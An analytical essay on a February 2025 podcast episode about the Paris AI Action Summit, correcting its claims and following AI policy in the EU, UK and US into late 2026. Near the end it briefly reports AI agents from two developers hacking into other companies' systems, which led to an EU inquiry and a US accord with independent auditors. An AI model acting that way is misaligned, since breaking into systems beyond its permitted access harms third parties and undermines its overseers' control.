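# The Tech Policy Press podcast episode on the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

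## What is the episode, and who speaks in it?

*Paths Diverge at the Paris AI Action Summit* is an episode of The Sunday Show, the podcast of the nonprofit publication Tech Policy Press. Justin Hendrix, the publication's chief executive and editor, presents the episode, which came out on 16 February 2025. The AI Action Summit, where political leaders, companies, researchers and campaigners met to discuss artificial intelligence, had ended in Paris five days earlier. Hendrix combines recordings of the leaders' speeches with recordings from a policy conference held in Washington on the summit's last day. He uses them to argue that the United States and Europe were drifting apart on AI, while governments in general were losing interest in restraining the technology and wanted to get as much out of it as they could.

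### The summit and its predecessors

The Paris summit was the third in a series that began with a narrower focus on AI safety, which in these meetings means preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control. Representatives of 29 governments and a few AI companies held the first summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, where AI companies made voluntary safety commitments.

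France and India co-chaired the Paris meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was much bigger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, in *AI Action Summit*, announced a week of events around it. Scientists held a conference on 6 and 7 February, and a weekend of public events on AI and culture followed. The Grand Palais, a large exhibition hall, hosted a forum on the 10th for officials, businesses, researchers, artists and civil society (rights organisations, unions, campaigners and other groups outside government). Heads of state and government held their own session there on the 11th.

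The summit's five official themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global AI governance (Global Times, 2025). Safety, which had been the whole agenda at Bletchley Park, was now one part of "trust in AI".

### A montage from Washington

The episode runs for 23 minutes, according to the episode list of Tech Policy Press (2025). Hendrix plays 21 clips from 11 speakers and links them with narration. He interviews nobody, whereas most of the podcast's episodes from those months are interviews, often half an hour or longer, in which he or a colleague talks to an author or a few experts.

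On 11 February he was in Washington for State of the Net, an annual conference on internet policy, not in Paris for the leaders' speeches. He arrived at the conference "just hours after" the speeches ended. His Paris material consists of excerpts from politicians' public remarks, plus one clip from Sky News. Nobody in the episode describes how delegates negotiated the final text or what they said to each other in private. That is a reasonable limit for a short programme five days after the event, but listeners learn little about the summit beyond what leaders wanted the public to hear.

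The speakers, in order of first appearance, are these:

| Speaker | Position in February 2025 | Clips | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Macron | President of France, co-chair of the summit | 2 | Acceleration and sovereignty; near the end, equal access to AI |
| Narendra Modi | Prime Minister of India, co-chair of the summit | 1 | Governance as a way to promote innovation |
| Henna Virkkunen | Executive vice-president of the European Commission for technology, security and democracy | 2 | The EU's digital laws, and complaints about bureaucracy |
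| Ursula von der Leyen | President of the European Commission | 2 | A single EU rulebook, less red tape, new investment |
| JD Vance | Vice President of the United States | 4 | American dominance in AI, and the faults of European regulation |
| Jay Obernolte | Republican congressman from California | 1 | Regulation by existing agencies, each in its own sector |
| Edward Markey | Democratic senator from Massachusetts | 1 | The closeness of technology firms to President Trump |
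| Samir Jain | Vice president of policy, Center for Democracy & Technology | 3 | American leadership, enforcement of EU law, state laws |
| Olivia Zhu | Former assistant director for AI policy in the Biden White House | 2 | The cost of complying with EU law and with many state laws |
| Neil Chilson | Head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies | 2 | Corporate resistance to EU rules, and narrow state laws |
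| Meredith Whittaker | President of Signal, the organisation behind the encrypted messaging app | 1 | Privacy, and democratic control of AI |

Jain, Zhu and Chilson spoke on one panel about AI regulation in the US, which Mohar Chatterjee of Politico moderated. Obernolte and Markey spoke separately at the same conference.

### The thesis and the order of the clips

Hendrix states his thesis more firmly in the written introduction than on air. He writes that the remarks of EU and US leaders showed "significant divergence on how to think about AI", but that nations, on balance, are "moving decisively toward innovation and exploitation of this technology", with less and less interest in "containing it or restricting it". On air, he credits the idea of a shift to people who had written for Tech Policy Press before the summit, and says that the framing of the Paris discussions "seems to indicate"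 it.

The two claims are compatible, but they need different evidence. Listeners can hear a split between Europe and the US when leaders criticise each other's policies. A movement away from restraint is a change over time, so hearing it would require comparing what the same governments said at Bletchley Park or Seoul. Hendrix mentions that the series began "under the banner of AI safety", but he plays no audio from either of those summits, so listeners have to make the comparison themselves.

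The order of the episode's clips makes the movement easy to feel. It opens with a newsreel of the Paris exhibition of 1937. Hendrix then recalls the Universal Exposition of 1900, for which France built the Grand Palais and where visitors marvelled at the escalator, talking films and the dry cell battery. This opening places AI in a line of exhibited inventions before any politician speaks. Macron follows, calling this "a time of innovation and acceleration", and Modi adds that governance should also promote innovation.

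The next clips are from two European Commission speakers, Virkkunen and von der Leyen, who both talk first about rules and then about easing them. Virkkunen names the main EU laws, including the AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms handle content. Hendrix then cuts to her acknowledging that start-ups and industry complain of too much bureaucracy. Von der Leyen defends the AI Act as one set of rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones, and moments later promises to cut red tape. In her second clip, she cites €150 billion in pledges from business and investors and €50 billion from the EU.

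By the time Vance speaks, the Europeans have already conceded that regulation can be a burden, so his four clips sound like a harder push in a direction everybody is already taking. Hendrix also introduces the other half of his thesis here, remarking that the gulf between Europe and the US "appeared only to widen". Vance attacks the DSA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, by name, and the Washington speakers then continue the argument. Obernolte contrasts the AI Act with the American practice of leaving each industry to its own regulator. Zhu and Chilson discuss what European law costs American companies.

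Jain's comments fit the thesis less well. He asks whether other countries will follow the Trump administration, or whether Europe "and others" will keep emphasizing safety and basic regulation. He calls it "up in the air" whether the US will continue to lead AI policy. He leaves open much of what Hendrix's introduction treats as decided, and Hendrix deserves credit for keeping the clip.

The episode also gives little support for the word "nations". The Paris speakers represent France, India, the EU and the US, and Modi speaks only one sentence of 22 words. (He probably said "risks and rivalries", but Hendrix's transcript has "managing this and rivalries", which omits the sentence's only reference to danger.) China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also addressed the summit, but neither is in the episode. Near the end, Hendrix asks where India,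 China and developing countries will end up, which is hard to reconcile with a confident statement about where nations are going.

### What gets the time

About half of the episode's text comes from Washington, despite its title. Jain, Zhu and Chilson account for roughly a third of the text, and Jain speaks about as many words as Vance. The last part of the panel is about American state laws, which have no direct connection to Paris, and Hendrix asks there whether the US will end up with one federal policy or a patchwork of state laws.

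Public-interest AI and activists get little time in the episode. The summit launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, meaning AI that serves the public and answers to it. The foundation was one of the summit's main practical results, but it appears in only one sentence, at the end of von der Leyen's passage on investment, where she says that the EU supports it. Hendrix does not explain what it is. Activists appear only in the final clip, from Whittaker, which Hendrix introduces by saying that they will keep pushing regardless of what governments agree. That position is prominent, but it is their only appearance, although civil society was an official participant in the summit and public-interest AI was the first of its themes.

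The podcast returned to AI policy on 16 March 2025, when Hendrix interviewed Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office for part of the Biden presidency. In *Top 15 Most Listened Tech Policy Press Podcasts in 2025*, Hendrix (2025) says they discussed the course of AI policy under Trump and policies that put people ahead of technology and corporations. His description does not mention Paris, so the interview follows up on the episode's themes more than on the summit. The interview ranked fourteenth of the year's 86 episodes, and the Paris episode did not make the top fifteen.

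### How many countries signed?

Near the end, Hendrix says that the US and the UK did not sign the summit's final communique, but that more than 70 other nations did. He means the Paris statement, a non-binding text in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI. He is right about the US and the UK, but his count of signatories is too high.

The French presidency released the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on 11 February with a numbered list of 73 signatories. The first 58 entries are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list has 57 countries. The other 15 entries are organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD, the French university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy that lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, making 58 countries,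 plus the European Union and the African Union Commission.

Hendrix may have mistaken the 73 at the foot of the French list for a number of countries. There is no other obvious way to get 70. One line of the list reads "European Commission (and the 27 member states)", but all 27 are also listed separately, so that line adds no countries.

Journalists were not consistent either:

- The Brussels Times, in *Paris Summit* (2025), gave 58 countries, the same as the Canadian list.
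- The Associated Press (2025) wrote of "more than 60 nations".
- HRD, in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, counted 64 signatories. These included the EU and the African Union Commission, so at most 62 were countries.
- Agence Europe, in *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, wrote of "around a hundred countries", which looks like a confusion with the number that attended.

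The best-supported count is 58 countries. Hendrix's overcount makes the US and the UK look slightly more isolated than they were, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

Jain's employer, the Center for Democracy and Technology, is number 66 on the French list and had signed the text that the United States declined to sign. Hendrix does not tell listeners this, and they hear Jain as an outside observer of the split between the United States and the rest.

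### Who spoke last?

Hendrix also says, wrongly, that the summit "concluded" with Vance's speech. The best record of the morning of 11 February comes from David Sanger of *The New York Times*, who was travelling with Vance and filing notes for the rest of the press. Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, reports that Vance arrived a little before 10, heard a short talk by Macron and a much longer one by Modi, and took the stage at 10:50. Sanger mentions no speech by von der Leyen before Vance's, so she probably spoke after him.

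The summit then continued until the early afternoon, according to Agence Europe, and both co-chairs spoke again. Photo captions at News4JAX (2025) describe a closing speech by Macron. The Embassy of India in Paris (2025) lists an opening and a concluding address by Modi, and the text of the concluding address is available as *PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit* (2025). Modi welcomed the new foundation and offered to host the next summit, which India did in February 2026. The page is timestamped 17:35 in India, or 13:05 in Paris, more than two hours after Vance began speaking. It is unclear whether Modi or Macron spoke last.

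The slip may come from how the session was labelled. The European Commission (2025) files the video of von der Leyen's speech under the summit's "closing session". If organisers used that label for the whole leaders' meeting on the second day, Vance did speak in the closing session, but near its start.

The mistake somewhat affects how the episode sounds. Hendrix plays von der Leyen first and then Vance, as the climax of the Paris half, so Vance seems to be answering a European case for regulation. In the hall, Vance probably spoke first. If so, von der Leyen's audience had already heard the American vice president warn foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on US technology companies when she defended the AI Act and promised to cut red tape.

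## Did the Paris summit turn away from AI safety?

The clips of the two co-chairs are weak evidence for the shift that Hendrix describes. Macron speaks of a "dilemma" between fear and hope, then settles it by calling AI a competition and "a matter of sovereignty" for everyone taking part. Modi adds an aim to governance without dropping any. Neither clip shows that the speaker previously held a different view. The only other support for a change is Hendrix's brief reference to earlier Tech Policy Press contributors, whom Hendrix does not name.

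### Why "safety" left the title

Of the contributors, Hugo Neuillé addresses the claim most directly. In *From Safety To Action* (2025), written five days before the summit opened, he took the new name, "AI Action Summit", as a sign of a growth-oriented agenda. He quoted Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, who led the preparations, to explain the change. She said safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which keeps people from being "on the front foot". She said the organisers chose "action" to show, after two summits, that "you're not just meeting to meet".

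Neuillé called the interview recent, but Bouverot gave it to the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024) on 19 July 2024, before Donald Trump had won the presidential election. She said she didn't know how the election would go. France had therefore chosen its direction well before Vance had any say in American policy. South Korea had already moved partly in the same direction by dropping "safety" from the name of the Seoul summit and making innovation and inclusion main themes, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, pointed out that July.

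Bouverot's case was mostly about the audience. She wanted a summit for people in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia as well as for specialists, and she asked what a discussion of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, would mean to citizens around the world. She preferred to talk about detecting cancer, changing education and dealing with climate change. She also opposed any further voluntary commitments from companies. She wanted to review the existing ones and then move towards technical standards, with companies publishing how well they met them. If the summit had delivered this, it would have been stricter than the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

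### What the governments signed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, devotes a long paragraph to frontier AI. The signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not. They worried about deliberate misuse and about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that does not do what people want. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies in response, including tools for safety testing.

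Governments at the earlier summits did not agree to hold AI back. The Bletchley Declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and recommends that countries consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Hendrix overstates the earlier restraint when he writes that nations are moving away from "containing it or restricting it".

Seoul produced more specific promises. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes these as the points at which a model's abilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and includes biological and chemical weapons among its examples. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, each promised to define when a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it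 would stay below that threshold, and publish both in a safety framework before the summit in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) goes surprisingly far for a voluntary document, committing each company to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

The Paris statement is a different kind of text. In the copy from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories list six priorities:

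- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation, without market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability "for people and the planet"
- international cooperation on governance

"Safe" is the fifth of seven adjectives in the statement's second item. A three-sentence paragraph further down covers trust and safety. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. They promise to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. They don't mention loss of control, biological and chemical weapons, or the thresholds that ministers had agreed to develop.

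A crude word count shows how far the emphasis moved. "Risk" or "risks" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration and once in the Paris statement. The Bletchley text is longer, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. "Innovation" occurs twice in the Bletchley text and three times in the Paris one. So the statement supports half of Hendrix's thesis. It drops severe risk, but most of what it adds is about access, inclusion, jobs, energy and help for developing countries.

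The push for innovation was much stronger in the speeches and investment announcements than in the final text, so the speeches alone give a simpler picture of the change. Mark Scott, in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), judged that the summit had turned its attention "almost exclusively" to competition, but acknowledged that the final text still included safety, inclusion and sustainability.

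The lists of signatories also make it possible to compare the summits over time, which the episode does not do. Of the 29 signatories at Bletchley Park, 23 signed again in Paris, including France, India, China, Germany, Japan and the EU. The six that did not were the US, the UK, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Most of the governments that had warned of catastrophe in 2023 signed a text without that warning 15 months later. This is better evidence of a shift than anything Hendrix plays in the episode, but it shows little about regulation, since no government took on a binding duty at any of the three summits.

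### The promise that fell due in Paris

The companies kept their commitments better than the little attention given to them suggests. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* lists new safety frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, had not produced one. In *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli also found that many signatories had kept their commitments.

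But no company presented its framework at the summit, Caroli adds. Companies used the stage to talk about innovation and show off new products. The governments also didn't say in their statement which companies had met the deadline, although Bouverot had promised to take stock. Organisations were still joining the Seoul commitments on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page. The deadline seems to have got some companies to publish their frameworks, but the summit did almost nothing with them.

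### Two refusals

Hendrix mentions the American and British refusals to sign together, which makes them sound like one decision, but the reasons were different, at least officially. A British spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the text and signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Twycross (2025), a government minister, gave the same explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

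The US gave no official reasons, the Law Gazette reported. Caroli at CSIS writes that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Courtney Lang, of the technology trade association ITI, offered another explanation in *Lawfare Daily* (Frazier, Givens and colleagues, 2025): the administration was three weeks old and had not yet written its AI plan. Both explanations may be true, but neither relates to the British complaint that the statement was too weak on security.

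Not everybody believed the British government's reason for refusing to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green suggested in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that the refusal was partly meant to keep Britain close to Washington, which Downing Street denied. No document settles the question, but the government then rebuilt its AI institute around security, which is at least consistent with the official reason.

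### A loss or a correction?

People who worried about advanced AI were angry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a leading voice on AI risk, said that "you cannot have innovation without safety". Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, complained that leaders had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley Park. He told the Taipei Times (2025) that the summit should have dealt with the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment published weeks earlier, and that governments should have turned the voluntary commitments into requirements to test new systems before release and share the results. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the political theorist Rob Reich described a "demotion of safety concerns to an afterthought" at a time when AI developers themselves were predicting radical change.

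Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, saw the same change and welcomed it. Public Digital (2025), a consultancy, cited his comparison of the summits' language as evidence of a "fundamental shift". He agrees with the critics about the facts in his analysis on the eTrade for all site, where he explains that to "note" the safety commitments is diplomatic wording that "falls just short of ignoring" them. But he argues that Bletchley Park had focused governments on speculative long-term dangers, and that Paris brought them back to jobs, consumer protection, the public good and the power of a few large companies. His best example is the explicit call to avoid market concentration, since Bletchley has nothing similar.

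Still, the correction was less complete than Kurbalija suggests. The Bletchley signatories had also said that fairness, bias, privacy and data protection needed attention. The words "bias" and "privacy" do not appear in the Paris statement. It added some present-day concerns and dropped others, so a reader who cares only about current harms has reasons to prefer either text.

MacCarthy (2025) argues more narrowly, in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, that fear of human extinction distracted governments from risks they could assess, such as AI that helps amateurs make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. He describes the news from Paris as a "refocus" on genuine risks. That description fits the government institutes that test AI models much better than it fits the Paris statement, which mentions neither weapons nor cyberattacks.

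On 31 January, just before the summit, France inaugurated a body for such testing called INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security. According to LNE (2025), the national metrology laboratory, it brings together LNE itself, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the research institute Inria and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* explains that INESIA is only a grouping of existing organisations, with no legal personality of its own. During the week of the summit, ANSSI also presented an analysis of the cyber risks to AI systems, co-signed by 19 international partners. French officials kept working on the technical side of safety while their president and his envoy played it down in public.

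### The institutes change their names

Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The details indicate that safety was not over, though people often cite the change as the clearest sign that it was. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". It would concentrate on "the most serious risks", including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and gain a team working on criminal misuse. It would stop looking at bias and freedom of speech.

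So the UK government dropped its focus on bias, a present-day harm, but kept its focus on severe harms, almost the reverse of what happened to the joint statement in Paris. Birtwistle told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Kyle still included loss of control among the risks. In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, he said that the country had to consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

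The American change went deeper. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The centre also took on opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, a task that has little to do with safety.

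Yet Lutnick also told the centre to test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", through voluntary agreements with developers. The testing continued, and the national-security taskforce had grown to more than ten government agencies by May 2026, according to a note that NIST, the centre's parent agency, added to its *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The word "demonstrable" leaves out a good deal, and people who worry about future loss of control have reason to dislike it. But the government has expanded the group that tests for dangerous AI, which it would not have done if it had lost interest in the problem.

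### New Delhi and Geneva

The joint declarations kept moving in the direction Paris had set. India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration has seven themes, including secure and trusted systems, economic growth, science, social empowerment and wider access to AI resources (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The main sentence on secure and trusted systems calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" a foundation for trust and for "societal and economic benefits". According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the text contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives.

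ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the United States and Britain signed this time. According to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, the 88 endorsers at the close were 86 countries and two international organisations, and the total later reached 91. The American signature suggests that the Trump administration had objected to something in the Paris text, or to its timing, rather than to joint declarations in general. The British signature is harder to explain, because the government had found too little practical clarity in Paris but accepted a text with no concrete commitments a year later. The security theme may have been enough for Britain, or it may have found signing easier alongside the United States.

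Some critics concluded that the series had lost its purpose. *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, an article in The European, observed that every summit since Bletchley Park had left "safety" out of its title, and compared the meetings to "a high-end trade fair". Caroli had reported after Paris that some European officials were considering asking for the summits to end, so that governments could concentrate on existing international bodies. The summits continued, however, alongside a new UN forum. The Paris signatories had promised to help start the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. There the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced that the next AI summit would take place in the same city on 21 and 22 June 2027.

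The Swiss government published its outline in August 2026. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). The two priorities are to make AI a source of innovation, well-being and social progress, and to develop and use it reliably and responsibly. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN laboratory until 2025, will lead the work on a budget of almost six million francs. Rösti has said that Switzerland wants developing countries to take part and governance to work in practice. In July, he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as dangers, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). These are closer to the concerns of Paris than to those of Bletchley Park.

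## Were the speakers right about Europe, Washington and the US states?

Unlike a summit declaration, the AI Act, the DSA and the GDPR are legally binding on companies. Most of the argument in the episode is about laws like these, and much of what the speakers said can be checked against the events of the following 22 months.

### Vance's case and the European reply

Vance begins by claiming that AI is too promising for the usual caution. He says restricting it now would paralyse the technology and "unfairly benefit incumbents". He adds that the United States leads in chips, algorithms and applications and plans to stay ahead, and he invites other countries to copy its light rules. But he says America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. His examples are the DSA, which he says polices adults' opinions as misinformation, and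 the GDPR, which he says costs small firms so much that some block European users.

Vance's full speech was broader than the clips Hendrix plays. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists four priorities: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and helping workers. The clips include almost nothing on the last two.

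Vance's point about incumbents is plausible, since a large company can afford lawyers more easily than a start-up can. But his own government's lighter approach also gave incumbents an advantage. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework that asks developers to share powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A month later it still had not published the text, whereas any start-up can read the AI Act. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the big companies had read the framework in a preview that open-source developers largely missed.

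Von der Leyen replies that the AI Act helps business by replacing 27 sets of rules with one. The published text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, also contains the sentence "And safety is in the interest of business", which appears incorrectly in Hendrix's transcript as "safeties in the interest of business". The error matters because this sentence is the closest any European speaker in the episode comes to contradicting Vance directly. Virkkunen likewise calls a fair, safe and democratic digital environment the "cornerstone" of EU law. Both then discuss the burden of bureaucracy, which von der Leyen promises to reduce.

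The €200 billion investment von der Leyen announced was a target, and three quarters of it depended on private pledges. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes one specific item, a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", large computing sites for developing the most complex models.

Reporters drew opposite conclusions from the same morning. The Associated Press saw a widening three-way rift between the United States, Europe and China. Bortoletto (2025) wrote in *Von der Leyen’s “European way” to artificial intelligence* that Brussels "appeared to align with Washington". The AP's description fits the laws then in force, but European leaders wanted to move in the direction Bortoletto described.

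### How much red tape did Europe cut?

The Commission proposed its changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. They took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules for high-risk AI were due to apply. Those rules cover uses such as hiring, credit, education and critical infrastructure. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives their new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

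Late technical standards, as well as lobbying, contributed to the delay. European standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025 for the standards that companies would use to show compliance. They had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research note.

Von der Leyen has kept her promise mainly by postponing deadlines in the AI Act, whose requirements have changed less. White & Case advises clients that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". Raposo (2026), who thinks that the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The omnibus even tightens the Act in places. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and it gives more power to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises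 general-purpose models. The proposed changes to the GDPR, one of Vance's two targets, are still under negotiation.

Her single rulebook also depends on national authorities to enforce much of it. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Is the AI Act a licensing system?

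Obernolte told the Washington conference that the EU was creating "a nearly universal licensing requirement" for all but the lowest-risk uses of AI. This is wrong on both counts. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable:** the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work.
- **High:** providers must meet detailed requirements before they sell a system.
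- **Limited:** the main duty is transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- **Minimal or none:** the Act adds no specific duties.

The Commission says that most AI systems pose limited to no risk, so the heavy requirements do not apply to them. The requirements also do not amount to licensing, since providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Outside bodies check only certain categories, such as some biometric systems and products that already needed certification. Obernolte's complaint about new bureaucracy is better supported, because the Act created new bodies and a good deal of paperwork.

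On 23 July 2026, Obernolte himself became a sponsor of frontier regulation when he and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as a "risk-based framework" for advanced AI. It is far narrower than the AI Act, but it still departs from leaving AI to each industry's existing regulator.

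### Compliance, resistance and enforcement

Zhu expected American companies to take the AI Act as seriously as they had taken the GDPR, and to spend heavily on compliance. She had worked at Microsoft Research and Amazon, where she managed engineers who spent nearly all their time on GDPR compliance. Her evidence is first-hand, but it comes from two of the richest companies in the world, and she gives no figures. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems have not taken effect, so their cost is not yet known.

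Chilson instead expected companies to push back this time, with the Trump administration as an ally. He argued that they had spent a fortune on the GDPR and the EU had fined them anyway. He also said AI companies were already withholding products from Europe, which he didn't remember social media companies doing. But Meta kept its social network Threads out of the EU for five months in 2023. He was right about AI. Meta had held back some models and Apple had delayed its AI features, though Apple brought them to the EU in April 2025.

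The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, tested whether developers would resist openly. The code is voluntary but gives them a recognised way to meet their duties under the Act. Meta refused to sign, and Musk's company xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. A later code on marking AI-generated content attracted more than 180 signatories, including OpenAI, according to 高. Most large developers formally cooperated while industry lobbied for easier rules, so Zhu's forecast has held up better than Chilson's.

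Jain made the best prediction in the episode. He said the laws had passed at a high level and the fight would now be about how the EU implemented and enforced them. For example, on 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, Musk's social network. It objected to paid blue ticks that misled users about who was verified, a poor public archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted data.

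Vance had attacked the expected fine as a punishment for refusing to censor, but none of the three grounds for it concerns the removal of opinions. A separate inquiry into illegal content and disinformation on X, which is closer to his complaint, remained open. American pressure had not stopped the fine, but later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country.

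The AI Act reached the same stage in 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

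A harder case followed when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported in October that the AI Office was investigating both. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office is also short of people. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

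### Did the United States end up alone?

Jain also asked whether the rest of the world would follow the Trump administration. He assumed, reasonably in February 2025, that the administration would keep the position Vance had set out, but it later changed that position.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that federal officials dismissed the national security risks of AI and mostly tried to override state safety laws until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary pre-release review of up to 30 days for the most cyber-capable models. The order gave the government no authority to block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

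The hacking incidents pushed the White House further. On 29 September, Trump and the leading AI companies signed an accord in which the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to stop their systems from hacking others in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called it a formal version of industry self-regulation. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors and face January dates for control standards and board reviews.

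Europe and the United States moved closer together, Europe on the timing of its rules and the United States on the dangers of advanced models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. In November Brussels was hoping for a global AI deal after the US midterm elections, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The two sides still differ, mostly on enforcement. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules, while the White House relies on companies to keep their commitments.

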